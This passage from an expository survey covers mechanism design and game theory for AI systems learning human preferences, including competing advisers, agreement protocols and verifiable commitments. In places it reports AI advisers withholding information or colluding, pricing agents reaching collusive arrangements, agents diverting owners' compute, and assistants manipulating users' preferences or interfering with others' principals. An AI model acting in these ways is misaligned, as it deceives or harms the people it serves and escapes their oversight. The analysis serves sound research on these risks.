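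Under this payment rule, reporting both preferences and size truthfully is a dominant strategy. The guarantee holds approximately if the reported reward functions contain small errors. Sun and colleagues report that experiments with real language models support the theory. Unlike the median-based algorithm, the rule accounts for the strength of preferences and doesn't require the model to adjust each feature independently. But it requires every participant to value money and the model's answers on a common scale, so a wealthy group has more influence than a poor one with the same needs.

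Charging is also more practical with customers than with raters. A hospital that commissions a model might accept a bill based on how much its preferences worsen the model for the other participants, but people who rate answers expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments, which they describe as often impractical in real-world applications.

Some methods instead reward raters for honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that collects feedback from the same workers over many rounds and gives their answers different weights. The paper calls a mechanism truthful if honest workers end up with more influence or pay over the whole period than they would by lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses peer prediction, in which a rater's pay depends on how their answers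 relate to those of other raters. This can make honesty an equilibrium even when there is no correct answer to check against.

The size of such a reward matters if raters care about the resulting model. A small bonus may be enough to keep a rater honest if they only mildly prefer short answers. A company that expects to earn much more than the bonus if the model recommends its products would lie. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge would rise with the harm a participant's report causes the other participants, but it would not include harm to users who took no part in the training.

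## Competition between advisers as a protection for the user

Rivalry between AI systems can distort what they learn about people, but it can also protect a user who consults several of them. An adviser that withholds useful information risks losing its influence to one that reveals it. In their slides *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica note that this idea has a long tradition in political and legal thought, from rules on media ownership to courts in which two sides argue.

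Economists study competition between advisers with two models. In cheap talk, advisers learn the facts and then say whatever they like, without penalty. In Bayesian persuasion, each adviser commits beforehand to a rule for what it will say in each situation, and the user knows the rule. In both models, the advisers know facts that the user doesn't, but nobody has to infer what the user wants. The results therefore apply to advice and don't show that competition stops preference learners from misleading each other.

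### Several informed experts

Suppose Ruth wants to know how much heating and lighting to install in her flat. A heating company's adviser wants her to buy too much heating but has no stake in the lighting. The reverse is true of a lighting company's adviser. If both know what the flat needs, Ruth can ask each about the other's product. Neither gains by lying, because its answer affects only the purchase in which it has no stake.

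Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that this works far more generally. If a question has several dimensions and there is more than one adviser, there is usually an equilibrium in which the advisers reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. For advisers who report simultaneously and whose losses grow with the square of the distance from their ideal, an earlier version of the paper shows that it is sufficient for their ideal points to be linearly independent. For two advisers, this means that their biases don't lie along the same line. Ruth can then rely on each adviser in the direction at right angles to its bias. This method would fail if both companies sold only heating.

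The theorem shows only that full revelation is possible. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the advisers send uninformative messages and Ruth ignores them. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a small version of the game in the laboratory and confirmed that a listener can extract more information from two senders than from one. How much more depended partly on whether each sender agreed with the listener about one of the dimensions.

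Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) shows that, in Bayesian persuasion, competition between advisers can increase or reduce the information that users receive. Competition is certain to reveal at least as much as collusion would, whatever the advisers want, if and only if (roughly) each adviser can add any information it likes to what the others reveal. No adviser can take back what another has disclosed, so an outcome can't last if even one adviser would prefer the user to know more. The condition can fail if, for example, each adviser can reveal only one of several facts.

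Other results support the same conclusion under narrower assumptions. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) proves that similar sellers competing for one customer each disclose more as their number grows, and disclose everything in the limit. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two senders who spoke in turn revealed more in total than one sender did. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) proves that a user who chooses a single adviser gets the full benefit of the advisers' information if the advisers are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences.

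### Advisers with different biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend Bayesian persuasion to a user who talks with several AI systems, none of which fully shares her goals. The game has five steps:

1. Each company commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its adviser replies given what the adviser knows and what the user has said so far. In practice, the company deploys a model with fixed weights and a refusal policy.
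2. The user sees these rules and decides how to question the advisers and how to act on their answers.
3. Chance determines the facts, and the user and the advisers each observe some of them.
4. The user talks to the advisers separately for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The user acts. Her payoff and the companies' payoffs depend on her action and the facts.

The companies care about what the user does, and gain nothing merely from being her choice. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be company i's. The main condition, approximate market alignment, requires weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

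| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

The convex hull of the companies' utilities is the set of all their weighted averages. Apart from the constant, the user's utility must lie within ε of this hull, but nobody needs to know the weights.

Suppose Ruth values comfort and low bills equally, so her weights are (0.5, 0.5). Advisers with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) satisfy the condition exactly, because their average is (0.5, 0.5). Advisers with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) don't, because every weighted average of the two gives comfort a weight of at least 0.7. If comfort and savings can each take any value from 0 to 1, ε is at least 0.2 for this second pair.

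In a constructed example, Ruth can buy radiators, which provide a comfort of 0.6 and save nothing, or insulation, which adds no comfort but saves 1 in suitable flats and 0.4 in unsuitable ones. Half of all flats are suitable, and only the advisers know whether hers is.

| Weights on comfort and bills | Radiators | Insulation, suitable flat | Insulation, unsuitable flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
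| Adviser (0.8, 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Adviser (0.7, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Adviser (0.2, 0.8) | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Without advice, Ruth buys insulation and gets 0.35 on average. If she knew whether her flat was suitable, she would get 0.40. The adviser with weights (0.8, 0.2) always prefers radiators, so it recommends them for every unsuitable flat and half of the suitable ones. When Ruth hears this recommendation, the chance that her flat is suitable is one third, which makes insulation worth 0.30, the same as radiators. If she follows the advice, she still gets only 0.35 on average. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) examines how much a user can gain when the only adviser is misaligned.

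Suppose Ruth can use whichever adviser serves her better. A rival with weights (0.7, 0.3) makes no difference, because it also prefers radiators in every flat and has no reason to reveal more. A rival with weights (0.2, 0.8) can win Ruth over by identifying every suitable flat, which gets her to buy the insulation it favours. If it also recommended insulation for unsuitable flats, the first adviser could win her back by exposing this. With this rival, the only stable outcome is that Ruth learns which flats are suitable, and she gets 0.40.

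### What the theorems guarantee

The proof generalises this example. Suppose the user is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. Any company could then deploy the aligned adviser's rule, and she would choose that company. In equilibrium, no company prefers the resulting outcome to the present one, so no weighted average of the companies' utilities is higher in that outcome either. Since the user's utility is within ε of such an average in both outcomes, she can't be more than 2ε worse off than with the aligned adviser.

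Collina and colleagues prove three versions, which differ in how the user behaves.

| How the user consults the advisers | Further assumption | Largest loss in any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| She questions all of them and responds optimally | An aligned adviser could teach her the best action | 2ε |
| She reports her beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, picks the better action | Her information and the advisers' are substitutes, so having one makes the other less useful | 2ε plus errors from the conversation and her choice |
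| She tests them and uses only the best one | None | 2ε |

The guarantee for an imperfectly rational user is very loose. Reducing just one of its error terms to 0.1 takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ rounds when the user chooses between two actions and the conversation has a 1 per cent chance of failing. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Using only the best adviser gives a simpler guarantee and resembles how an employer might test several models and sign a contract for one.

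Giving advisers different biases isn't enough to protect the user if the advisers ignore each other. In an example from the paper, a judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. A prosecutor who ignores the defence reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone, whereas she would get 2 if she knew the truth.

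All the versions assume that the user draws correct conclusions from what the advisers say. This assumption fails for customers who can't tell that an advertisement is false, which is one reason training for approval could make the models in El and Zou's experiments more deceptive. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and name the user's reasoning as one of its idealisations. They also expect the assumption of commitment to become less realistic as AI systems begin to adapt over time.

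### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a mixture of misaligned systems can match a user better than any single one. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which represented the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, which represented the advisers. In a second test, language models rated films under 100 prompts, and the average human rating represented the user.

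With all 100 advisers available, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single adviser's on ethics and about 75 per cent lower on films. It used only about 18 advisers on ethics and 26 on films. The ethics results are less informative because the same model played both the user and the advisers.

A more realistic test used opinion surveys to compare the answers of individual Americans with those of nine language models. The best combination of models consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did. However, these tests measure average error, while the theorems need a bound that holds for every action and every state of the facts.

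The researchers also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and often better. In most cases, adding a second adviser helped her considerably.

One of their constructed markets shows the process. In each of three situations, assumed here to be equally likely, one option is worth 0.92 to the user and a safe option is worth 0.78. All five advisers value the safe option at 0.70. Advisers 1, 2 and 3 each value the user's best option at 0.95 in one situation and at 0.10 in the other two, while advisers 4 and 5 always value it at 0.10.

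If all five advisers recommended the safe option, the user would get 0.78. Adviser 1 can gain by recommending the user's best option in situation 1, which raises the user's average to 0.83, so she chooses adviser 1. Adviser 2 then copies this rule and adds the user's best option in situation 2, which raises her average to 0.87. Adviser 3 does the same for situation 3, which raises it to 0.92. This market doesn't exactly satisfy the convex-hull condition, because no weighted average of the advisers' preferences ranks the user's best option above the safe one in all three situations. The condition is therefore not necessary for a good outcome, although it is sufficient.

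### Many users

A single user in this model can stand for many people only if they all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) allows users to differ. Its weaker condition divides each company's utility into parts, one for each user, and requires each user's utility to be close to a non-negative combination of the companies' parts for that user. If companies can offer every user a different adviser, a company can win over one user without changing what it tells the others. Each user then does nearly as well as with an aligned adviser that has only the information the companies share.

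The guarantee fails if each company must offer everyone the same adviser, as with a model that anyone can download. In the paper's example, two users each guess a number or decline to answer. Company 1 gains a little if user 1 is right, but more if user 2 declines. Company 2 gains a little if user 2 is right, but more if user 1 declines. Anything a company reveals helps both users, so neither company reveals anything.

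A stronger condition restores the guarantee for companies that can reveal everything they know. Some companies' utilities must be close to non-negative combinations of the users' utilities. But a single new user with different preferences can remove this protection for everyone, whereas personalised advisers still protect the existing users.

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on survey data, using demographic groups to represent users and language models to represent companies. The error in fitting the stronger condition was about 30 to 40 per cent larger. With a single model, the stronger condition's guarantee also multiplied that error by at least 7, and in some cases by more than 10,000, but adding one or two models greatly reduced this factor.

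The theorem assumes that companies already know what each user wants. In practice, personalisation would require them to learn this, and a rival could interfere with the learning, as Ruth's assistant did with Karl's.

### Errors in the same direction

Collina and colleagues give two reasons to expect the convex-hull condition to hold. One is that commercial biases may cancel out. If every drug company sponsors a medical model that favours its own drugs, the average of the models favours no company. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias that all the companies share, such as an interest in having more drugs prescribed.

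The other reason is that developers may try to match the user's real preferences but make random errors. If the errors are independent and average zero, a large enough set of models will satisfy the condition. For ten actions and ten possible states, the paper's formula requires 415 models to keep ε within 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, many more than there are leading AI companies.

This argument fails if the models share errors. If training on similar data leads developers to give comfort a weight of 0.7 on average, the average of a million models will still be close to (0.7, 0.3). The mixture's weights can't be negative, so one model's error can't be subtracted from another's. Models trained on the same Chatbot Arena votes, for instance, would all inherit the voters' biases.

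The film experiment contains a sign of this problem. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a simple average of all 100 should have easily beaten every one of them, but it did worse than the best. Weighting the advisers unequally worked much better, so they still differed in useful ways. These advisers came from rewordings of similar prompts, and models from separate companies may have less in common. Even so, in the survey data, very conservative Americans were consistently the hardest political group to match with a mixture of models.

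Competition may also reduce the diversity that this protection depends on. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Raghavan that competing generative models tend to produce similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this. Collina and colleagues leave open how to audit a market for the convex-hull condition and how to train models to satisfy it.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a related limit in a model of AI agents that divert computing power from their owners' work. Diversion makes the remaining useful computing more valuable, so prices discourage diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss to everyone, and this risk reduces the return to honest work more than it reduces the agents' reward for diversion.

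### Collusion between advisers

The theorems rule out only outcomes that one company could improve for itself by acting alone. In the market with five advisers, competition leaves advisers 1, 2 and 3 with an average of 0.38 each and the other two with 0.10. If all five agreed to recommend the safe option, each would get 0.70 and the user would lose 0.14.

Such an agreement would collapse if the companies met only once, because adviser 1 could raise its payoff to 0.78 by breaking it. But companies release new models repeatedly. If they all return to competition permanently once anyone breaks the agreement, adviser 1 gains 0.08 once by breaking it and loses 0.32 in every later generation of models. The agreement then holds if each company values the next generation's payoff at least 21 per cent as much as the present one's.

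Experiments on pricing suggest that AI agents can reach such arrangements. In the benchmark case of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identical, patient agents settled on stable prices in all ten runs, after 195 rounds on average. Their written reasoning often mentioned stability and avoiding price wars. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that random changes in demand didn't prevent collusion. Its measure of the agents' profit gain was 0.44 without these changes and 0.45 to 0.48 with them.

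Advice is harder for companies to coordinate than prices. A company can check a rival's price at once, but it would have to ask the rival's model many questions to find out whether the model was still withholding the agreed information. Users would have the same difficulty detecting the agreement.

### Influence on what the user wants

In both papers by Collina and colleagues, the user's utility is fixed and advisers can change only her beliefs. If an adviser could also change her preferences, the guarantee would protect her much less. Suppose the first adviser gradually persuades Ruth to adopt its own weights, (0.8, 0.2). The convex-hull condition then holds exactly and, by the theorem, she does as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, judged by her new weights. She buys radiators whatever type of flat she has. By her original weights, this choice is worth 0.30, less than the 0.35 she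 would have had without advice.

A rival with weights (0.2, 0.8) would have reason to pull Ruth's preferences the other way. She would end up near her original weights only if the two advisers were about equally persuasive. Advisers with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) would both push her towards comfort.

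## Protocols that keep the interaction tractable

The guarantees for competing advisers describe an equilibrium, so they help a user only if the companies can find one. With several learners, finding an exact equilibrium can take far more computation than any company has. Protocols can make the problem easier by restricting the learners' objectives, their communication with each other or their actions.

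### Why the unrestricted problem is hard

In the two-player assistance game, only the person has private information. Both players see the state and each other's actions, so the person can work out what the learner believes about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact to turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent. That agent is an imagined coordinator that knows only what the learner knows. At each step it chooses the learner's action and a rule that specifies the person's action for each possible θ. The person applies the rule to her true θ, and the coordinator updates its belief after seeing her action.

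This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent plans without seeing the whole state. It can still be very large. If the person has three actions and θ has 20 possible values, the coordinator chooses among 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) rules at each step.

A second learner makes planning harder because the two may observe different things. If one of Ruth's robots sees her put a mug back on the desk while the other is in the kitchen, neither knows exactly what the other believes, so a coordinator has no shared belief to track. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, even if they share a reward and one designer plans for them in advance. The table compares this with planning for one agent over a limited number of steps.

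| Planning problem | Complexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees the whole state | P-complete | The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem |
| One agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, but there is probably no polynomial-time method |
| Two or more agents each see part of the state | NEXP-complete | There is certainly no polynomial-time method, and exact solutions most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case |

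A small example shows where the double exponential comes from. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a robot makes one of two possible observations and then chooses between two actions. A policy specifies an action for each of the 2,046 possible sequences of observations, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. A single planner can avoid comparing them all by working backwards from the last step, finding the best action after each of about 700,000 sequences of observations and actions. Two robots can't do this separately, because the best action for one depends on what the other would do after every sequence it might have seen.

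Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it without knowing the other's square. The agents lose a point if their tiles break the rules, for instance if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match. They can be sure of not losing a point only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole floor, which may have exponentially more squares than the problem's description has symbols.

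Some restricted versions are much easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) studied problems in which, for example, each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world. They solved some problems with a fixed goal in polynomial time. They also found that letting the agents communicate doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they considered. Communication does remove the extra difficulty if it makes every observation public, because the agents then have a common belief again (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). But learners with competing principals have a reason to keep some observations private.

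When the learners' rewards differ, there may be no plan that is best for all of them, and the usual aim is a Nash equilibrium. Finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes PPAD as a class of problems in which a particular combinatorial principle guarantees that a solution exists. The solution can still be hard to find, much as someone at a dead end in an enormous building whose corridors have no junctions knows that the corridor must have another end, but may have to walk an exponentially long way to reach it.

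*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why this differs from the better-known NP-completeness. NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes, so the hard part is finding one.

Researchers first proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players, then for three, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended the proof to two. Accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), it stays PPAD-complete even if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the game grows.

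A mediator can make an equilibrium easier to find. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the advice. For games written as a table of payoffs, a computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time. In games with many steps, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reports that finding even a weaker version is PPAD-hard if the players' rules for choosing actions must stay the same over time.

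These results concern finding an equilibrium from scratch. Learners can skip the search if a protocol's designers have already proved which strategy is best, as they have for strategyproof voting rules.

### What one learner can manage

Worst-case results don't rule out good approximate solutions to particular problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved an assistance game in which a player builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a game about placing blocks. Only the player sees the plan, so the assistant has to infer it from what the player does. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. The player and the assistant each gain 1 point for a correct block and lose 1 for a wrong one.

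PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, performed badly. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early on were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero separates predicting the player's plan from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The assistant then simulates possible sequences of moves, as the chess program AlphaZero does, and uses the results to improve the network.

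In tests with a simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned to imitate a human expert built only about 3 per cent. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. If a player removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed similar ones.

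Laidlaw and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to improve PPO by rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks instead. The assistant would then have a reason to interfere with its own principal even without a rival.

AssistanceZero also depends on a fixed model of how people act, which the researchers based on 18 building sessions with five people. Fixing the person's behaviour reduces the assistant's task to a POMDP. A second assistant from another maker would change what the person does, so the model could become inaccurate. The experiment shows that one learner can handle a very large set of possible preferences, but it doesn't test several learners.

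### Giving every learner the same payoff

The simplest restriction is to require every learner to maximise the same reward, V. Economists have known since the 1970s that the combination of policies with the highest V is then a Nash equilibrium, because no learner can raise V further by changing only its own policy.

Finding the joint optimum is often impractical. Ten robots with three actions each have 59,049 possible combinations of actions in a single step, and each additional robot triples that number. Practical methods usually make small improvements until none is left, so they may stop at a local optimum, where a player might still gain from a large change of policy.

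Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that if players in interchangeable positions all follow the same policy, and that policy is locally optimal, no player can raise the common payoff by changing its action alone. Suppose one of n identical players could gain g by changing its action. If all n instead chose the new action with a small probability p, the common payoff would rise by about n × p × g, so the original policy wasn't a local optimum.

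In one of their examples, two identical taxis must each drive to a residential area or a business area, with a group of passengers waiting in each. The payoff is 2 if they go to different places and 1 if they go to the same place. If each taxi independently goes to the business area with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, so each taxi tosses a coin, for an expected payoff of 1.5. Neither can improve on this alone, because wherever it goes, the other will be there half the time.

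The guarantee doesn't ensure the best outcome, since the taxis would get 2 if they agreed to go to different places. It also covers only changes by one player. If both taxis continue to learn separately, they can move away from the coin toss at the same time. The payoff is 1.52 if one chooses the business area 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, but it falls to 1.48 if both choose it 60 per cent of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of games, a symmetric optimum is unstable in this way whenever at least one player randomises.

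Symmetry is a realistic assumption for copies of one product. Even robots that will have different jobs count as symmetric if one company writes the same program for all of them and each is equally likely to get any job. The assumption is less realistic for assistants from different makers.

The assumption of a common payoff is more fragile. Suppose each learner's payoff differs from V by at most δ in every outcome. A learner that switches away from the joint optimum can't raise V, so it can't raise its own payoff by more than 2δ. Small differences therefore create only a small incentive to switch. The shared value prior is meant to make the differences small by assumption, but the owners may want different things.

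A maker programs a common payoff into its product and can later change it. If Ruth replaced an assistant that maximised both flatmates' comfort with one that served only her, Karl could not tell from the flat's temperature which reward the assistant had.

### Exchanging predictions until they agree

Learners with different goals can still compare predictions. In an agreement protocol, two learners take turns announcing their estimates, each revising its own after hearing the other's, until the two are close. The idea comes from a theorem the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule from the same prior, and their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on.

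Suppose two assistants are estimating whether Ruth would like the heating on, and both begin with a probability of one half. Each has one independent clue, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The first assistant's clue points to yes, so it announces 0.8. The second assistant's clue points to no, so its initial estimate is 0.2. It infers the first clue from the announced 0.8, combines the two clues and announces 0.5. The first assistant can now infer the second clue, and it agrees, without either assistant having had to describe its evidence.

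In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that two such agents agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of how much either of them knows. For N agents who send messages through a network, the bound is of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the greatest number of steps between any two of them.

Computing the messages is a bigger problem. Aaronson gives a method that imitates perfect Bayesian reasoning, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). If ε and δ are both 0.1, that exponent is on the order of a billion. He acknowledges that the method is impractical.

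*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) removes most of this burden by requiring less of the participants. Two parties meet every day to predict a new outcome, which they observe after their conversation. Each party's predictions must be calibrated conditional on what the other has just said. For example, across all the days on which one party said 0.7 in a given round just after the other had said 0.4, the outcomes must average 0.7. Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy this condition, and an efficient algorithm can adapt any prediction model to satisfy it approximately.

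The table shows how many rounds (one message each) they need to reach agreement on all but a fraction δ of days, provided there are enough days.

| What they exchange | Maximum number of rounds | Rounds if ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties exchange one number | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| Two parties exchange d numbers | d/(ε²δ) | 10,000 for d = 10 |
| Two parties exchange recommended actions | 1/(εδ) | 100 |
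| n parties exchange one number | 2n/(ε²δ) | 20,000 for n = 10 |

The first bound holds because disagreement leads to more accurate predictions. When two calibrated parties differ by at least ε, the next prediction's squared error is lower by about ε² on average. If more than a fraction δ of the conversations are still going, each round therefore lowers the average squared error over all days by about ε²δ. That average can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can last at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. For the same reason, longer conversations improve accuracy more.

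In this protocol, one party must be calibrated with respect to each of the others, while the others need to be calibrated only with respect to that party. The work required grows only in proportion to the number of parties, which makes the protocol unusually practical for large groups.

But the protocol assumes that participants are honest and gives them no incentive to be. Collina and colleagues mention that their work, like research on debates between language models, assumes that participants act in good faith. In the heating example, the second assistant could pretend that its clue also pointed to yes and announce 0.94. The first assistant would agree at once, and both would announce the wrong probability.

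Checking calibration over many days would expose an assistant that always did this, but not one that repeated what the other had said. If the first assistant's predictions are calibrated, so are the copies, and the conversation ends after two messages. An assistant can therefore hide everything it knows and still meet the condition.

Honest parties can also agree without learning much. Suppose two assistants each see a different toss of a fair coin and want to know whether the tosses match. Both put the probability at 0.5 and agree immediately, though their observations together would give the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the accuracy of the agreed estimate as an open question about these protocols. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) continues this work and shows that agreement is also fast under a condition based on regret, which requires that a party could not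 have done much better by consistently replacing one prediction with another.

Learning preferences creates a further difficulty, because calibration requires comparing predictions with outcomes. The assistants can observe whether Karl touches the thermostat, but they never observe θ. If Ruth's assistant cools the flat early and Karl puts on a jumper, two other assistants could agree perfectly, and correctly, that he will leave the thermostat alone, yet both be wrong about his preference.

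### Commitments that others can check

A learner may behave well if it can be sure the others will too. Suppose Ruth's and Karl's assistants each choose whether to interfere with the other's principal. Ruth's payoff comes first.

| | Karl's assistant leaves Ruth alone | Karl's assistant interferes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's assistant leaves Karl alone** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Ruth's assistant interferes** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

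Each assistant gains 1 by interfering, whatever the other does, so both interfere and each gets −2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising not to interfere doesn't help, because each assistant would still gain by breaking the promise.

The result may change if each program can read the other's code. Suppose each assistant follows the rule "leave the other person alone if I can prove that the other assistant will do the same". This looks circular, since each decision depends on the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the circle. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

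1. Let C be the statement that both assistants leave the other person alone.
2. If C has a proof, both programs will find it and follow their rule, which makes C true.
3. A formal system that can describe both programs can prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove C.
5. Both programs find this proof and leave the other person alone.

The original theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Andrew Critch proved a version for programs with limited resources in a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. According to Russell, the paper shows how transparency allows two such programs to reach a stable state of mutual trust instead of reasoning forever about each other. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had conjectured the result earlier.

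The rule also protects an assistant from exploitation. If the other program always interferes, the assistant cannot find a proof that it behaves well, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. The assistant therefore interferes too and gets −2 instead of −3.

Finding a proof can take exponentially long, but checking one is usually quick. Russell suggests making the idea practical with proof-carrying code, in which a supplier delivers a program with a formal proof that the program has some property. The recipient only has to check the proof. For example, Ruth's assistant might come with a proof that it never changes the temperature when Karl is due home within the hour.

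This works for properties that a programmer can state exactly. "Never manipulates Karl" is much harder to state, because it depends on how Karl reacts and on what he would otherwise have done. Most modern assistants are large neural networks. Publishing a network's parameters makes it literally transparent, but doesn't provide a short proof of how it will behave in conversation. The recipient must also be able to verify that the company is running the program it showed.

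Commitments can serve bad purposes equally well. In the vaccine game, readable code would let the manipulating learner commit to its threat to destroy all the vaccines. The companies that agree to withhold information from a user could use proofs to check that they are all keeping the agreement. A protocol of this type therefore needs rules about which commitments are allowed, and those rules would have to account for people who are not parties to the commitment.

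### Contracts and payments

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose the makers of Ruth's and Karl's assistants agree that the side whose assistant interferes pays the other a fine f. If only Ruth's assistant interferes, Ruth gets −f instead of 0 and Karl gets −3 + f. Leaving the other person alone is now better whenever f is greater than 1, whatever the other assistant does, so neither assistant has to calculate an equilibrium. But someone must be able to detect interference and collect the fine, and a cold flat doesn't prove that anyone tried to mislead Karl's assistant.

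Voluntary contracts also favour whatever produces the highest total payoff, which may include manipulation. In the completed vaccine game, team M gains 23 and team T loses 13 if person T is silenced. Team T would pay at most 13 to prevent this, which is too little for team M to accept. Team M could instead pay team T 18 to keep person T silent. Each team would then get 95, compared with 90 without the agreement, without anyone making a threat. But learner T still wouldn't learn what its principal wants.

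Paying a learner not to interfere also rewards it for being able to do harm. A maker could earn money by building an assistant that is good at interfering and then demanding payment for it not to interfere.

Learning agents can also work out payments for themselves. In the method from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, each agent j receives

(reward from the environment) + (sum of the rewards that the other agents send it).

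Each agent adjusts the reward it gives the others according to how this changes their behaviour and its own reward. In a game called Escape Room, for example, one robot earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another robot holds a lever and loses 1 by doing so. Both are better off if the first robot gives the second any amount between 1 and 10.

In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that agents can abuse these payments. They simulated robots in Escape Room and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the table for Ruth's and Karl's assistants. The robots treat the rewards they receive as genuine and cannot check them. When a hostile robot sent rewards unrelated to the task, the other robots stopped learning to cooperate and completed the task much less often.

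A selfish robot can gain by ignoring the payments others send. In Escape Room, such a robot consistently earned more than its partners. The group also learned faster. In the two-robot version, it took 12,500 practice rounds instead of 20,000. This may be because one robot did not respond to payments, which settled who would hold the lever. A payment system can therefore work well for the group while one member takes most of the benefit.

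The damage from a hostile robot depended on whether the others needed it. When one of four robots refused to take part, the rest still succeeded if two were enough to hold the lever, but their success rate was zero if the task needed three. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, designing tasks that depend on fewer robots, having robots explore partly independently of the payments, or letting a central unit manage policies and payments.

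Using real money would prevent senders from creating unlimited rewards, because a sender loses what the recipient gains. But a rich company could still pay other learners to act against their principals. The robots in these experiments also knew their own rewards and were not inferring human preferences. A learner that is still uncertain about θ should be especially careful with payments, because a reward from another company's system is no evidence of what the learner's own principal wants.

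### The four protocols compared

The protocols make different demands on companies, and each leaves some strategic behaviour possible.

| Protocol | Information needed | Computation | Strategic behaviour left open |
|---|---|---|---|
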